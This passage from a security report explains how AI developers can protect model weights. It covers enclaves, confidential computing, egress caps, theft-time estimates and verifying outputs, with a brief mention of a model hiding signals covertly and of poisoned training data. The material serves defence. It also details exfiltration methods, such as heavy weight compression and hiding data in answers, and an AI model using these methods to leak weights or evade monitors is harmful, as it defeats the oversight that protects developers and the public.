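Customers had no security setting that would have blocked the attack, and reading data this way left no log in the victim's tenant. Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* lists it with the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. But the discovery depended on a researcher trying an odd combination while he prepared conference talks, and a state intruder who found the flaw first would have had little reason to report it.

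### Which defenses would have mattered

Eight steps follow from these cases. The first limit what any one identity can open, the next make credentials harder to steal or misuse, and the last adds an alert for forgeries. The table leaves out one step, emergency accounts, because it preserves the defenders' own access. Nobody has rerun the attacks with these defenses in place, so the table's entries are judgments based on the published accounts.

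| Step | SolarWinds | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard | Entra ID flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity system | Protects the critical zone | Helps only with separate signing keys | Helps if no application spans both systems | Probably helps only with separate signing keys |
| Administrator tiers | Could block the route to the signing certificate | Unknown | Could expose the old application | No effect |
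| Signing keys in hardware | Prevents copying, but not misuse on the spot | Probably prevents the theft | No effect | No effect |
| Phishing-resistant login | Little effect | No effect | Blocks the first entry | No effect |
| Short sessions | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Two-person approval | Helps unless intruders forge both approvals | No effect | Could block the mailbox permissions | No effect |
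| Alerts on unmatched tokens | Helps | Helps | No effect | No effect |

### Separate systems and administrator tiers

A company should give its most valuable zone its own directory, accounts and sign-on service, and that zone should not accept logins from the office system. An intruder who forges office tokens, as in SolarWinds, then can't use them to log in to the zone. Microsoft recommends a milder separation, in which privileged cloud accounts exist only in the cloud and don't depend on the company's own servers.

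Two tenants at the same provider are not fully separate. Storm-0558's key or Mollema's token could have given an attacker access to both. Microsoft's national clouds, which it runs separately for some governments, use their own signing keys. Mollema thinks an attack on these clouds from the public cloud would probably have failed, though he had no access to test this. A company can avoid the shared key by running its own identity system in the critical zone, but it then needs staff who can maintain that system as well as a large provider would.

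Separation also depends on applications checking where each token came from. Microsoft kept personal and business keys in separate systems, and Entra ID kept tenants apart, but in both cases some software failed to make this check. Staff can easily test for this failure by presenting a valid office token to the critical zone and confirming that the zone rejects it.

Shared software can still expose both systems to the same attack. If both run the same network management product, one malicious update could compromise both, just as malicious Orion updates reached many separate organizations.

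Administrator tiers apply the same idea inside each system. Tier 0 contains the directory and sign-on servers, the signing keys, and everything that can control them, such as the console that manages their virtual machines. Other servers are in the next tier, and ordinary laptops are in the lowest. Administrators use a different account for each tier and log in only to machines in that tier, so an intruder on a laptop won't find a directory administrator's password there. For Tier 0 work, they use a dedicated workstation with no email or web browsing.

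To decide what belongs in Tier 0, staff can add accounts to the reachability graph, drawing an arrow from one account to another if the first can reset the second's password or change its rights. For example, a help-desk worker who can reset any password in the company, including a directory administrator's, is one step from controlling the directory. That worker's account belongs in Tier 0 unless staff remove its right to reset any password.

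In the SolarWinds cases, this exercise could have shown whether Orion had rights over the sign-on server. At Microsoft, it could have found the old test application that had Tier 0 privileges despite being in a test tenant. Whether it would have helped against Storm-0558 is unknown because nobody knows how the group obtained the key. Microsoft suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion through the laptop of an engineer from a company it had acquired, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found no direct evidence of a link.

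### Keys, logins and sessions

A hardware security module is a device that holds a private key and signs messages on request without ever releasing the key. An intruder can't copy the key and use it from abroad, but one who controls the sign-on server can still use the module to sign forged tokens for as long as the access lasts. If a SolarWinds victim had stored its key this way, the intruder's ability to forge tokens would have ended with the intruder's removal instead of being permanent, and the module could have logged each signing request. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends isolated key storage but acknowledges that ordinary modules may not cope with the largest cloud services.

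Regular replacement limits the damage if a key is stolen anyway. If keys are replaced automatically every 30 days and software rejects the old key at once, a stolen key works for at most 30 days, and for 15 on average. Storm-0558 was using its key 26 months after the planned retirement date. Midnight Blizzard and Mollema didn't need to steal a signing key, so neither measure would have affected them.

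Phishing-resistant login replaces codes and passwords with a passkey or a physical security key. The device signs a challenge tied to the real site's address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use. This would have stopped the password guessing that let Midnight Blizzard in, although an ordinary second factor would probably have been enough. It does not stop an attacker who forges login tokens instead of logging in.

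Attackers have turned to the procedures around login, such as password resets. Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues (2026) report in *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* that attackers now use passkeys as a pretext for deceiving staff. Microsoft (2026) found that intruders in another campaign abused self-service password resets and moved from individual accounts into the victim's wider cloud systems. Resetting an administrator's login should therefore require at least as much proof of identity as logging in, preferably given in person. Okunytė (2026) reported in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* that a breach of Entra data had exposed administrators' email addresses, so attackers may also know whom to contact.

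Shortening sessions from 24 hours to one gives an attacker less time to use a token stolen after a legitimate login, unless the attacker can renew it. Many applications also store a refresh token, which they exchange for new session tokens without asking the user to log in again. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that attackers have stolen refresh tokens from software vendors and used them to create valid sessions that bypass the second factor. Short sessions therefore help only if refresh tokens expire quickly too. Binding each token to a key on the user's device is a stronger defense because a copied token won't work elsewhere.

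None of this would have changed the four earlier cases much. Someone who forges tokens can choose the expiry time, and Midnight Blizzard's applications could request new tokens. Mollema's tokens lasted a full day and nobody could revoke them, but he could have requested another at any time.

### Two-person approval

Under a two-person rule, no single account can carry out a dangerous action, such as giving an application access to every mailbox or copying a complete set of model weights. One person submits a signed request that specifies the action, the target and a time limit. A colleague reads those details on a separate device and signs exactly that request with a personal hardware key. The system that holds the asset checks both signatures, grants the right, records who approved it and withdraws it when the time runs out.

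If the second approval is only a click on a page behind the company's single sign-on, an intruder with the signing key can log in as both people. An intruder with the top administrator role could create a fake second approver, much as Midnight Blizzard created a user to approve its applications. The list of approvers and their public keys therefore has to stay outside the identity system, and changing the list should take two people.

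The number of approvers matters too. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance per year of taking over any one administrator, independently of the others. With ten administrators, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance of getting at least two is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹,

or about 26%, so the rule cuts the risk by a little more than half. With three administrators, the chance of getting one is 27% and the chance of getting two is 2.8%, so it cuts the risk by nearly 90%. The real benefit is smaller because an intruder who has captured one administrator can learn from that person's messages how to deceive another. A busy colleague may also approve requests without reading them.

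A rule requiring approval for changes to applications could have stopped Midnight Blizzard from granting itself mailbox access, if the rule covered changes made by applications as well as by people. It could also have slowed the SolarWinds intruders when they added credentials to applications. Storm-0558 only read mail, so it would not have needed approval. A company that wants to prevent theft also has to require approval for bulk reading, which staff do far more often than they change permissions.

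### Emergency accounts

Under strict rules, a fault can lock out the defenders. Companies therefore keep a few emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, which work when the normal login service is down. Staff store the credentials for these accounts offline, for example on security keys in two safes, and any use sets off an alarm. Microsoft advises keeping as few of these accounts as possible. The accounts also help staff regain control when a breach forces them to reset the identity system.

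Emergency accounts, which skip the normal sign-in checks, would not have stopped any of the attacks. They make the other steps easier to accept, because a company that fears a lockout may leave its defenses weak. Microsoft, for example, stopped replacing old signing keys after an outage. But these accounts are also good targets. If staff protect one with only a password and forget about it, it resembles the test account that Midnight Blizzard found.

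### Tokens with no matching record

When an intruder uses a forged token, the application logs a login that the sign-on service never authorized. After SolarWinds, CISA advised comparing the application's log with the sign-on service's and investigating any login without a matching entry on the company's own servers. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google gives each credential a unique number where possible, records it in a database when it issues the credential, and checks that record when someone presents it. This can block a forgery immediately, whereas comparing logs finds it afterward.

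Microsoft could probably have caught Storm-0558 this way without the State Department's help, but its customers could not, because only Microsoft had records of the tokens it had issued. A provider's database also doesn't protect outside applications that check tokens without consulting it. An intruder who controls the sign-on server may be able to delete or invent entries, so the server should send its records immediately to a machine that the server's administrators can't alter.

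Missing or late log entries also produce false alarms. If a company has a million logins a day and 0.1% of the matching records are late or lost, staff get 1,000 false alerts a day and will soon ignore them. At the same error rate, a critical zone with 200 logins a day would produce one false alert every five days, which someone can investigate properly. This is another reason to give the zone its own identity system.

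Matching tokens to issuance records would not have exposed Midnight Blizzard, whose tokens were real. It would also have failed against Mollema's attack, because Microsoft kept no record of issuing Actor tokens. To catch misuse of real tokens, defenders need alerts based on what an account does after login, like the State Department's. Even those may miss an intruder using the account of a researcher who reads the weights every day.

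## Building an enclave around model weights

A developer can reduce the risk from a stolen researcher's account by giving very few people and machines access to the weights. To do this, the developer treats the rest of the company's network as hostile, moves the weights and the programs that need them into an enclave, and decides what may cross its boundary.

### Which work needs the weights

The designer starts by listing every job that uses the model and asking whether it needs the weights themselves or only the model's output. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public answer. It is a draft by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level. It identifies four jobs that need direct access to the weights. Training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose)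 change the weights. Inference, or running the finished model, uses them in every calculation. Mechanistic interpretability examines them to study how a model's internal numbers produce its behavior.

Parts of these jobs can still happen elsewhere. The table applies the task force's division to a typical developer's work.

| Work | Inside the enclave | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Computing updates to the weights | Preparing data and trying out code on small models |
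| Inference | Running the model | Writing prompts and reading answers |
| Fine-tuning | Updating the weights | Choosing examples and judging results |
| Interpretability | Reading the model's internal values | Developing the method on a less dangerous model |
| Experiments by AI models | Running the model that plans the experiment and writes its code | Running that code |
| Work on lower-risk models | Nothing | All of it |

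Thiergart and colleagues expect the main users of their design to be companies close to fully automating AI research. At such a company, AI models would write and run a large share of the experiments. The experiment code can run outside the enclave on confined machines with few privileges, so it doesn't have to pass the slow checks that enclave software does.

The designer also has to look for stray copies, because an enclave around the official copy doesn't protect them. Thiergart, who directs the task force, said in a talk called *Security* that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

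### Two boundaries, one inside the other

The task force designs for an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its version 0.1, published in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A company that adopted all of it would still need most ordinary high-security controls.

The outer boundary surrounds the air-gapped SL5 Network, where staff write code, run experiments and use the model. The inner boundaries surround the weight enclaves, which contain the weights and as little software as possible.

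The outer network may cover several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a distant data center, connected by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different manufacturer. Using different products made theft easier in the storage example, but here an eavesdropper has to break both devices. If each device independently has a 5% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that both do is 0.25%.

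These links are still a weak point. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link against a state.

The rules for the enclaves are stricter. Each enclave sits in a single facility and has no direct network link to another. Hardware also caps how much data can leave over the network, so staff have to carry anything as large as a full set of weights on encrypted drives.

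Suppose an intruder already controls an administrator's account on the outer network. The intruder can send the model prompts and read its answers, but can't open a coding session on a machine that holds the weights, because the task force bans interactive coding there. Enclave machines run only programs that staff have tested, approved and signed. Volt Typhoon's method of typing commands into built-in administration tools would be much harder to use there.

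The intruder's best remaining option may be to get a malicious program approved, much as the SolarWinds intruders hid code in a trusted vendor's updates. The computers that build and sign enclave software therefore need as much protection as the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) suggests that two parties compile the same source code separately and check that the results match. An intruder would then have to corrupt both build systems or hide the malicious code in the source, where a reviewer might notice it.

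The task force also requires two people to approve operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most strictly vetted group of staff. Rooms with access to the network have no wireless devices, and two cleared people must be present at all times. A nearby spy could extract information from radio signals escaping the enclave machines, so shielded racks cut those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might alter the signals to communicate covertly.

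The air gap doesn't keep out harmful data, because training takes in large amounts of outside material and an attacker can plant text in it that gives the model a hidden behavior. Staff hold all outside data in a separate area until automated checks clear it, and people review whatever the checks flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

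### Protecting the weights from their own server

Every AI accelerator sits in a server, called the host, whose ordinary processor sends it work. An intruder who takes over the host's operating system could read the weights from memory without breaking any network rule. The task force therefore wants the accelerator to protect itself from the host.

In this design, the weights reach the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from part of the accelerator's memory, decrypts the weights there, and encrypts its results before the host can read them. Traffic between accelerators is also encrypted. The accelerator accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer and programs signed by the company.

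Signing each program separately is not enough, because an intruder can combine approved programs to do harm. One approved program might load a block of weights into memory, and another might send a block of memory out as a finished answer. Running the two in sequence on the same block would leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and note that current products lack a defense against it.

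The task force sees two possible remedies. In the first, the accelerator's firmware checks that programs run only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this without having to trust the host's processor. In the second, engineers merge the whole job into one fixed program and check it for leaks. A company can do that without the chip maker's help, but it makes the software harder to build. The task force doesn't yet know whether either remedy is practical for training and interpretability, where the work changes often.

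### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is the commercial technology closest to this design. It runs a program in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Vendors often call this area an enclave too, but it is a feature of a chip, while a weight enclave is a guarded part of a network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a sealed environment can receive a model:

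1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a separate key server. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary storage.
2. The host starts a loading program in the sealed environment. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the program and of the software beneath it.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the public key. This statement is the attestation.
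4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones.
5. If they match, the key server encrypts the weights key with the program's public key and sends it back. Only that program can open it.
6. The program decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator.

At the last step, an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator produces a second attestation and releases its session keys only after the whole chain passes, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The weights are then encrypted on the link from the processor, in the accelerator's memory and on the links between accelerators.

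An attestation is evidence that a genuine chip loaded a specific program. It does not show whether that program has a bug that leaks the weights, and it cannot be trusted if someone has stolen its signing key.

Staff have to remove the fingerprint of each retired version of the loading program from the approved list immediately. If they replace a flawed version but leave its fingerprint on the list, an intruder can start the old version, exploit the flaw and receive the weights key.

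The key server is another target. For convenience, many companies would use the one their cloud provider offers, but an intruder with a cloud administrator's account could then change its rules and request the key directly. That would bring back the identity problem the sealed environment was supposed to solve. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 as requiring the key to be created and kept inside the sealed environment. The other conditions are protection against physical attack and code that is specified in advance, audited and signed.

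### Where the hardware protection fails

Confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both work because current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value while the key is unchanged, so an observer can learn which values stand for which data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix would require changing the processor's encryption hardware.

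*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that attackers can use TEE.fail to extract the key that certifies attestations on Intel's system. They could then sign a false attestation for a machine with no protection, and a key server that trusted it would send them the key that decrypts the weights.

AMD plans no fix for memory bus interposition because its system doesn't cover physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) took the same position on the research. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a wider trend of vendors accepting weaker resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. It puts the slowdown from the encrypted link between processor and accelerator at under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

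Guards and locked rooms help because both attacks require someone to install a device, and *TEE Anchor* describes tightly guarded data centers as more resistant. These measures help less against a bribed technician or a server altered before delivery, and not at all against the software-only attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, which extracted the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

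A flaw in the host's Intel or AMD processor can expose weights on an Nvidia accelerator. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that Nvidia's H100 needs a trusted environment on that processor. The H100 also leaves its own memory and its links to other accelerators unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Blackwell encrypts both, but Thiergart and colleagues write that it still depends on the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code.

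Nvidia also kept its system compatible with existing software. A 2025 security analysis, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that this made the system much more complex and gave intruders more places to attack. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

Newer hardware may close some of these gaps. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 accelerators, and partners were due to offer it from the second half of 2026. Wider encryption doesn't by itself remove the dependence on the host's processor. For now, confidential computing is useful as a layer inside a guarded enclave, but it is a poor substitute for the enclave itself.

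### RAND's data center for finished models

A developer that only needs to run a finished model can build something simpler. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a facility for that one job, with strict partitions and one-way data diodes. Engineers formally verify the protocols that pass data between partitions, proving mathematically that the protocols behave as specified.

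| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's data center |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside | Training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability | Inference |
| Software | New code after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Outside connections | None, apart from encrypted links between the company's own sites | Limited, with one-way links |
| Readiness | Needs features that current accelerators lack | Uses proven technology |
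| Intended users | Developers close to automating AI research | National security, emergency response and pilot projects |

Much of this design's strength comes from its fixed software. Engineers can more easily prove properties of a small program that rarely changes than of research code that changes every day. But a proof covers only what they specified, so a correct protocol wouldn't prevent an attack on the memory modules if the specification never mentioned them.

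Because the model's answers need a way out, the security of the design depends heavily on what the outgoing protocol lets through.

RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facility unsuitable for general use. It says developers could build one today, but the next step it recommends is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim still needs testing.

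### What isolation costs

Training across several sites is affected most, because partial results too large for the capped network path have to travel on encrypted drives. A job that exchanges results every ten seconds does so 8,640 times a day, while a courier with a drive might manage one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, might work with daily exchanges, but they call the idea speculative and admit that training across sites may be infeasible.

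Research also slows down. Suppose an interpretability researcher normally tries 20 small changes to a program in a day. If testing and signing each version takes four hours, the researcher can try only two in an eight-hour day. Developing the method outside the enclave on a less dangerous model avoids most of the delay, unless the behavior under study appears only in the strongest model.

Some of the burden falls on staff. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues expect protection against the most capable states to involve intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Their study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, is about protecting research ideas rather than weights, but the measures overlap. Some might require years of preparation and government support. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without the government's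 help.

Hardware has the longest delay. Chip makers must design security features into an accelerator before finalizing it for manufacturing, and customers can't add them later. If a new design takes three years to reach customers, features that a developer requests in early 2027 will arrive in 2030. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, so on that assumption the accelerators would need to be in design already. The task force lists whether suitable accelerators will exist in time as an open question.

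Even that date may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. On its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology predicts that without a special effort, developers will automate AI research before they reach SL5.

### Could a commercial developer accept it?

A developer could fairly object that this design would put it out of business. Its customers couldn't reach a model on the SL5 Network. A rival without enclaves could train across several sites, let researchers work directly on its newest model and release it sooner. Even supporters of stronger security accept part of this argument. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and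 a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, but the paper also calls for public investment in protections that no single company can justify commercially. Several of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI developers.

The task force replies that the most valuable models will increasingly create their value by doing research inside the company rather than by serving customers. Such a model doesn't need a public connection. Developers also don't have to take on the full burden of SL5 now. The task force wants them to prepare the buildings, hardware and staff in advance so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to give American industry and the government that option.

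The reply is convincing for models that stay inside the company but much weaker for those it sells access to. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for six months and then sells access for a year. At the earlier rate of 0.05 thefts per year, the risk of theft over those 18 months is about 7%. A perfect enclave during the first six months would lower that risk only to about 5%, because the model spends the next twelve months on machines that customers can reach.

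The developer can still use confidential computing, signed code and a narrow gateway to protect the copies that serve customers. But against a top-priority state operation, the strict enclave is most valuable for a model the developer never intends to sell, either because the model is too dangerous or because it is more useful doing research for the developer.

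## Limiting and detecting bulk data movement

A model that serves customers has to send its answers out of the enclave, and an intruder inside can try to send the weights out the same way. Defenders can watch outgoing traffic for signs of theft. They can also limit it so tightly that sending out the weights would take months, even if nobody notices the theft.

### Watching for unusual traffic

NIST's exfiltration control, which Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft, lists the usual detection methods. Firewalls check that outgoing traffic has the expected format. Monitoring software looks for beaconing, the regular signals that malware sends to its operators, and compares the amount and type of traffic with what is normal. Data-loss prevention tools scan outgoing files for protected content. NIST also tells organizations to run exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out.

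A patient intruder can get around most of these measures. Encrypting a file hides its contents from a data-loss tool, and thieves can hide data in outputs that look normal. Volume baselines are harder to fool, but a simple alarm misses slow thefts. Suppose a server sends 40 gigabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and staff set an alarm at 70. An intruder who takes five gigabytes a day, enough to remove a two-terabyte model in 400 days, would set off the alarm two or three times, which staff could easily put down to busy days.

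The theft is much easier to see in the totals. Over 90 days the extra traffic adds up to 450 gigabytes, while a 90-day total normally varies by only about 95 gigabytes (10 × √90, if the days are independent). But many companies delete their logs after 90 days, and if the intruder arrived before staff recorded the baseline, the baseline includes the stolen data. Salt Typhoon's operators evidently also knew that busy machines make good cover, because their traffic varies more from day to day.

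The CIA had almost no records to check when it lost its own hacking tools. In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had tools from the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, a collection it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. Investigators couldn't narrow the range because the network where the center developed its tools had no user activity monitoring and no robust server audit. Staff also shared administrator passwords, and the center had no effective controls on removable drives. The network still met all of the agency's requirements at the time.

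The CIA learned of the theft a year later, from WikiLeaks. If a state had taken the data and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss." The employee, Joshua Schulte, received 40 years in prison for this and other crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*. The public has only a redacted excerpt of the task force's report, which became court evidence, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office. Much of the reasoning behind the estimate is therefore still secret.

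The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools. Its reasons were that the folder was better protected, that WikiLeaks had published older versions instead, and that the folder's size, several terabytes, "made it harder to export."

### A limit that works without an alarm

An egress cap helps protect model weights because they are large. If the only network link out of an enclave has a top speed of one megabyte per second, an intruder can't make it faster by commanding the computers at either end, so two terabytes take at least 23 days to cross. The cap does little to protect most secrets, because something as small as a password or an email crosses in a moment.

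When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put preliminary caps of this kind around its model weights. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to extract the weights undetected. It designed these protections mainly against non-state attackers, and it admitted in its full report that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect." To set the caps, the company also had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped its detection staff.

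The draft SL5 standard relies less on detection. Thiergart and colleagues call for a hardware-enforced cap on outbound data, which prevents the theft of weights "even if attempts go undetected." A software limit is weaker because an intruder with the right administrator's account can raise it. Each organization chooses the size of its cap, which should be low enough that a theft would take unacceptably long. They still recommend monitoring, including bandwidth accounting, which tracks how much data leaves.

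The cap has to apply to all outgoing traffic together. If a company runs the model on 1,000 servers and allows each one a megabyte per second, an intruder who controls them all can take a different thousandth of the file from each. Stealing the whole model then takes 33 minutes, compared with 23 days if the servers share a single one-megabyte cap. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe this kind of theft as too fast for any human response. If ten data centers each have their own one-megabyte cap, the theft takes a little over two days.

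Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker could also avoid the capped link for most of the data by copying an encrypted backup from a less protected service, and would then need only its key from the main servers. A typical 32-byte key passes through a cap of one megabyte per second in about 30 microseconds. The backup therefore needs its own cap or offline storage. A cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive, so the two-person rules for handling encrypted drives matter as much as the cap.

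### How long a theft takes

Brown and colleagues model a theft over the network with two formulas. In simplified form, the number of days it takes is

d = size ÷ (compression × usable outbound rate per day).

The usable rate is the part of the outgoing traffic that the thief can fill with stolen data. If p is the chance that defenders catch the thief on any one day, the theft succeeds with probability

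(1 − p)ᵈ,

because the thief has to escape notice every day until the last piece is out.

A cap of one megabyte per second allows 86.4 gigabytes out per day, so stealing an uncompressed two-terabyte model would take about 23 days (2,000 ÷ 86.4). The table also accounts for compression and for a check on the model's answers that limits a thief to 0.5% of the channel.

| Compression | Share of the channel the thief can use | Days needed | Success if p = 1% | Success if p = 0.25% |
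|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 23 | 79% | 94% |
| 16 times | All | 1.4 | 99% | Over 99% |
| 16 times | 0.5% | 289 | 5% | 48% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 46 | 63% | 89% |

Sixteenfold compression alone nearly defeats this cap. Adding the check cuts the thief's chance of success to about 5% if p is 1%, but better compression raises it back to 63%.

The last column uses a lower p because nobody has measured the real daily chance of discovery. Dwell times give a rough guide. If the chance is constant, intruders stay for an average of 1/p days, so the 393-day average in the BRICKSTORM cases corresponds to a p of about 0.25%. The real p may be higher for someone who fills a capped link every day, since the BRICKSTORM intruders mostly took small amounts and may have been harder to notice. It could also be lower, because the average leaves out intruders who are still undetected. Brown and colleagues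 use an even lower value, 0.1%, in their estimates.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same however much the thief sends, a simplification Brown and colleagues acknowledge. If the daily risk instead rose in proportion to the amount, a thief who halved the speed would halve the daily risk but double the number of days, and so gain nothing. Going slowly helps the thief when small amounts don't trigger an alarm, as with the fixed daily threshold in the earlier example.

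### How far weights can be compressed

A thief can compress a model much more than its developer would, because the thief can repair a badly damaged copy by retraining it. The developer needs the smaller version to run efficiently straight away, which in practice limits compression to about fourfold.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights. They divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with a close match from a shared table, and retrained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. They then evaluated it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

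| Version of Qwen2-1.5B | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| Lightly compressed | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| Heavily compressed | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| Extremely compressed | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Random weights with the same retraining | – | – | 25.6% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so the last row rules out retraining alone as the source of the model's knowledge. The paper's figure of sixteenfold compression with little loss is slightly high, since 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14.

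A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight and reaching only 65.5% at three bits. Brown and colleagues retrained it on 50 million tokens, one-twentieth as many as the smaller model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of less retraining.

The hundredfold figure is an extrapolation. Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, stayed numerically very close to the original when compressed 160-fold, to a tenth of a bit per weight. But limited resources prevented full evaluations of the Llama 3 models, and weights that are close on average may still work badly. In another family of models, the larger ones compressed with less error. If that trend continues, a frontier model would be easier to compress than any model tested. A cautious developer should plan for hundredfold compression, although the sixteenfold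 result is better supported.

These ratios assume that the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, but many developers already run models in a smaller format. A trillion weights at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, and compressing them to one bit each makes them only four times smaller. The thief still has to move 125 gigabytes whichever format the developer uses, so a developer should calculate the theft time from the number of weights, not the file size.

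Compression uses computing power on the victim's servers, which the formula ignores and staff may notice. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to be harder to compress, by giving its weights fewer patterns in common. This made compression only 3–10% less effective, which would lengthen the 1.4-day theft to 1.6 days at most.

### How much the model has to send

One megabyte per second is a very low limit for a popular service. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that limit, the service could have fewer than three million such users. Serving the 100 million users in their scenario takes three terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the whole model. A cap that allows this much traffic would also let an intruder steal two terabytes in 16 hours.

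However, a thief who wants to hide among ordinary customers can't use all of that traffic. Brown and colleagues estimate that an attacker could control at most 200,000 accounts without attracting attention and use up to a tenth of what those accounts receive. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, their formula gives very different results depending on what the service offers.

| What an average user receives each day | Time to steal the full model | Time with 32-fold compression |
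|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

An image or voice message takes up far more data than the text behind it, so Brown and colleagues suggest placing the systems that produce images and speech on separate machines, outside the tightest limit. The language model would send them short text instructions, and a thief on the language model's servers would have only that narrow text channel for moving data out.

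Developers can also shrink the text. Brown and colleagues credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with proposing in 2024 that developers limit uploads to what customers need and compress the model's answers to reduce that amount. Thiergart and colleagues write that an enclave can remove the model's reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many results into one. Their cap depends on the model being much larger than the outputs it has to send, and they write that a developer needs other controls if it isn't.

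The assumption holds best for a model that only employees use. If 1,000 researchers each read ten pages a day, the enclave has to send out 30 megabytes a day, or about 350 bytes per second. A thief who used all of that capacity would need more than 11 years to remove a two-terabyte model compressed sixteenfold, and nearly two years if it were compressed a hundredfold.

But the SL5 design is mainly for companies where AI agents do much of the research. If those agents write 1,000 times as much as the researchers read, the enclave sends 30 gigabytes a day, and the sixteenfold theft takes about four days. The task force suggests, among other things, that the strongest model send out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

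### Checking answers against a trusted copy

A developer that can't make the channel small enough can try to limit how much stolen data fits into the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues do this by recalculating a sample of those answers.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one using a pseudo-random number generated from a starting value called the seed. A second computer running the same model with the same prompt and seed should pick almost exactly the same tokens. A compromised server that hides data in an answer has to change some tokens, and the changes show up as mismatches between the two outputs.

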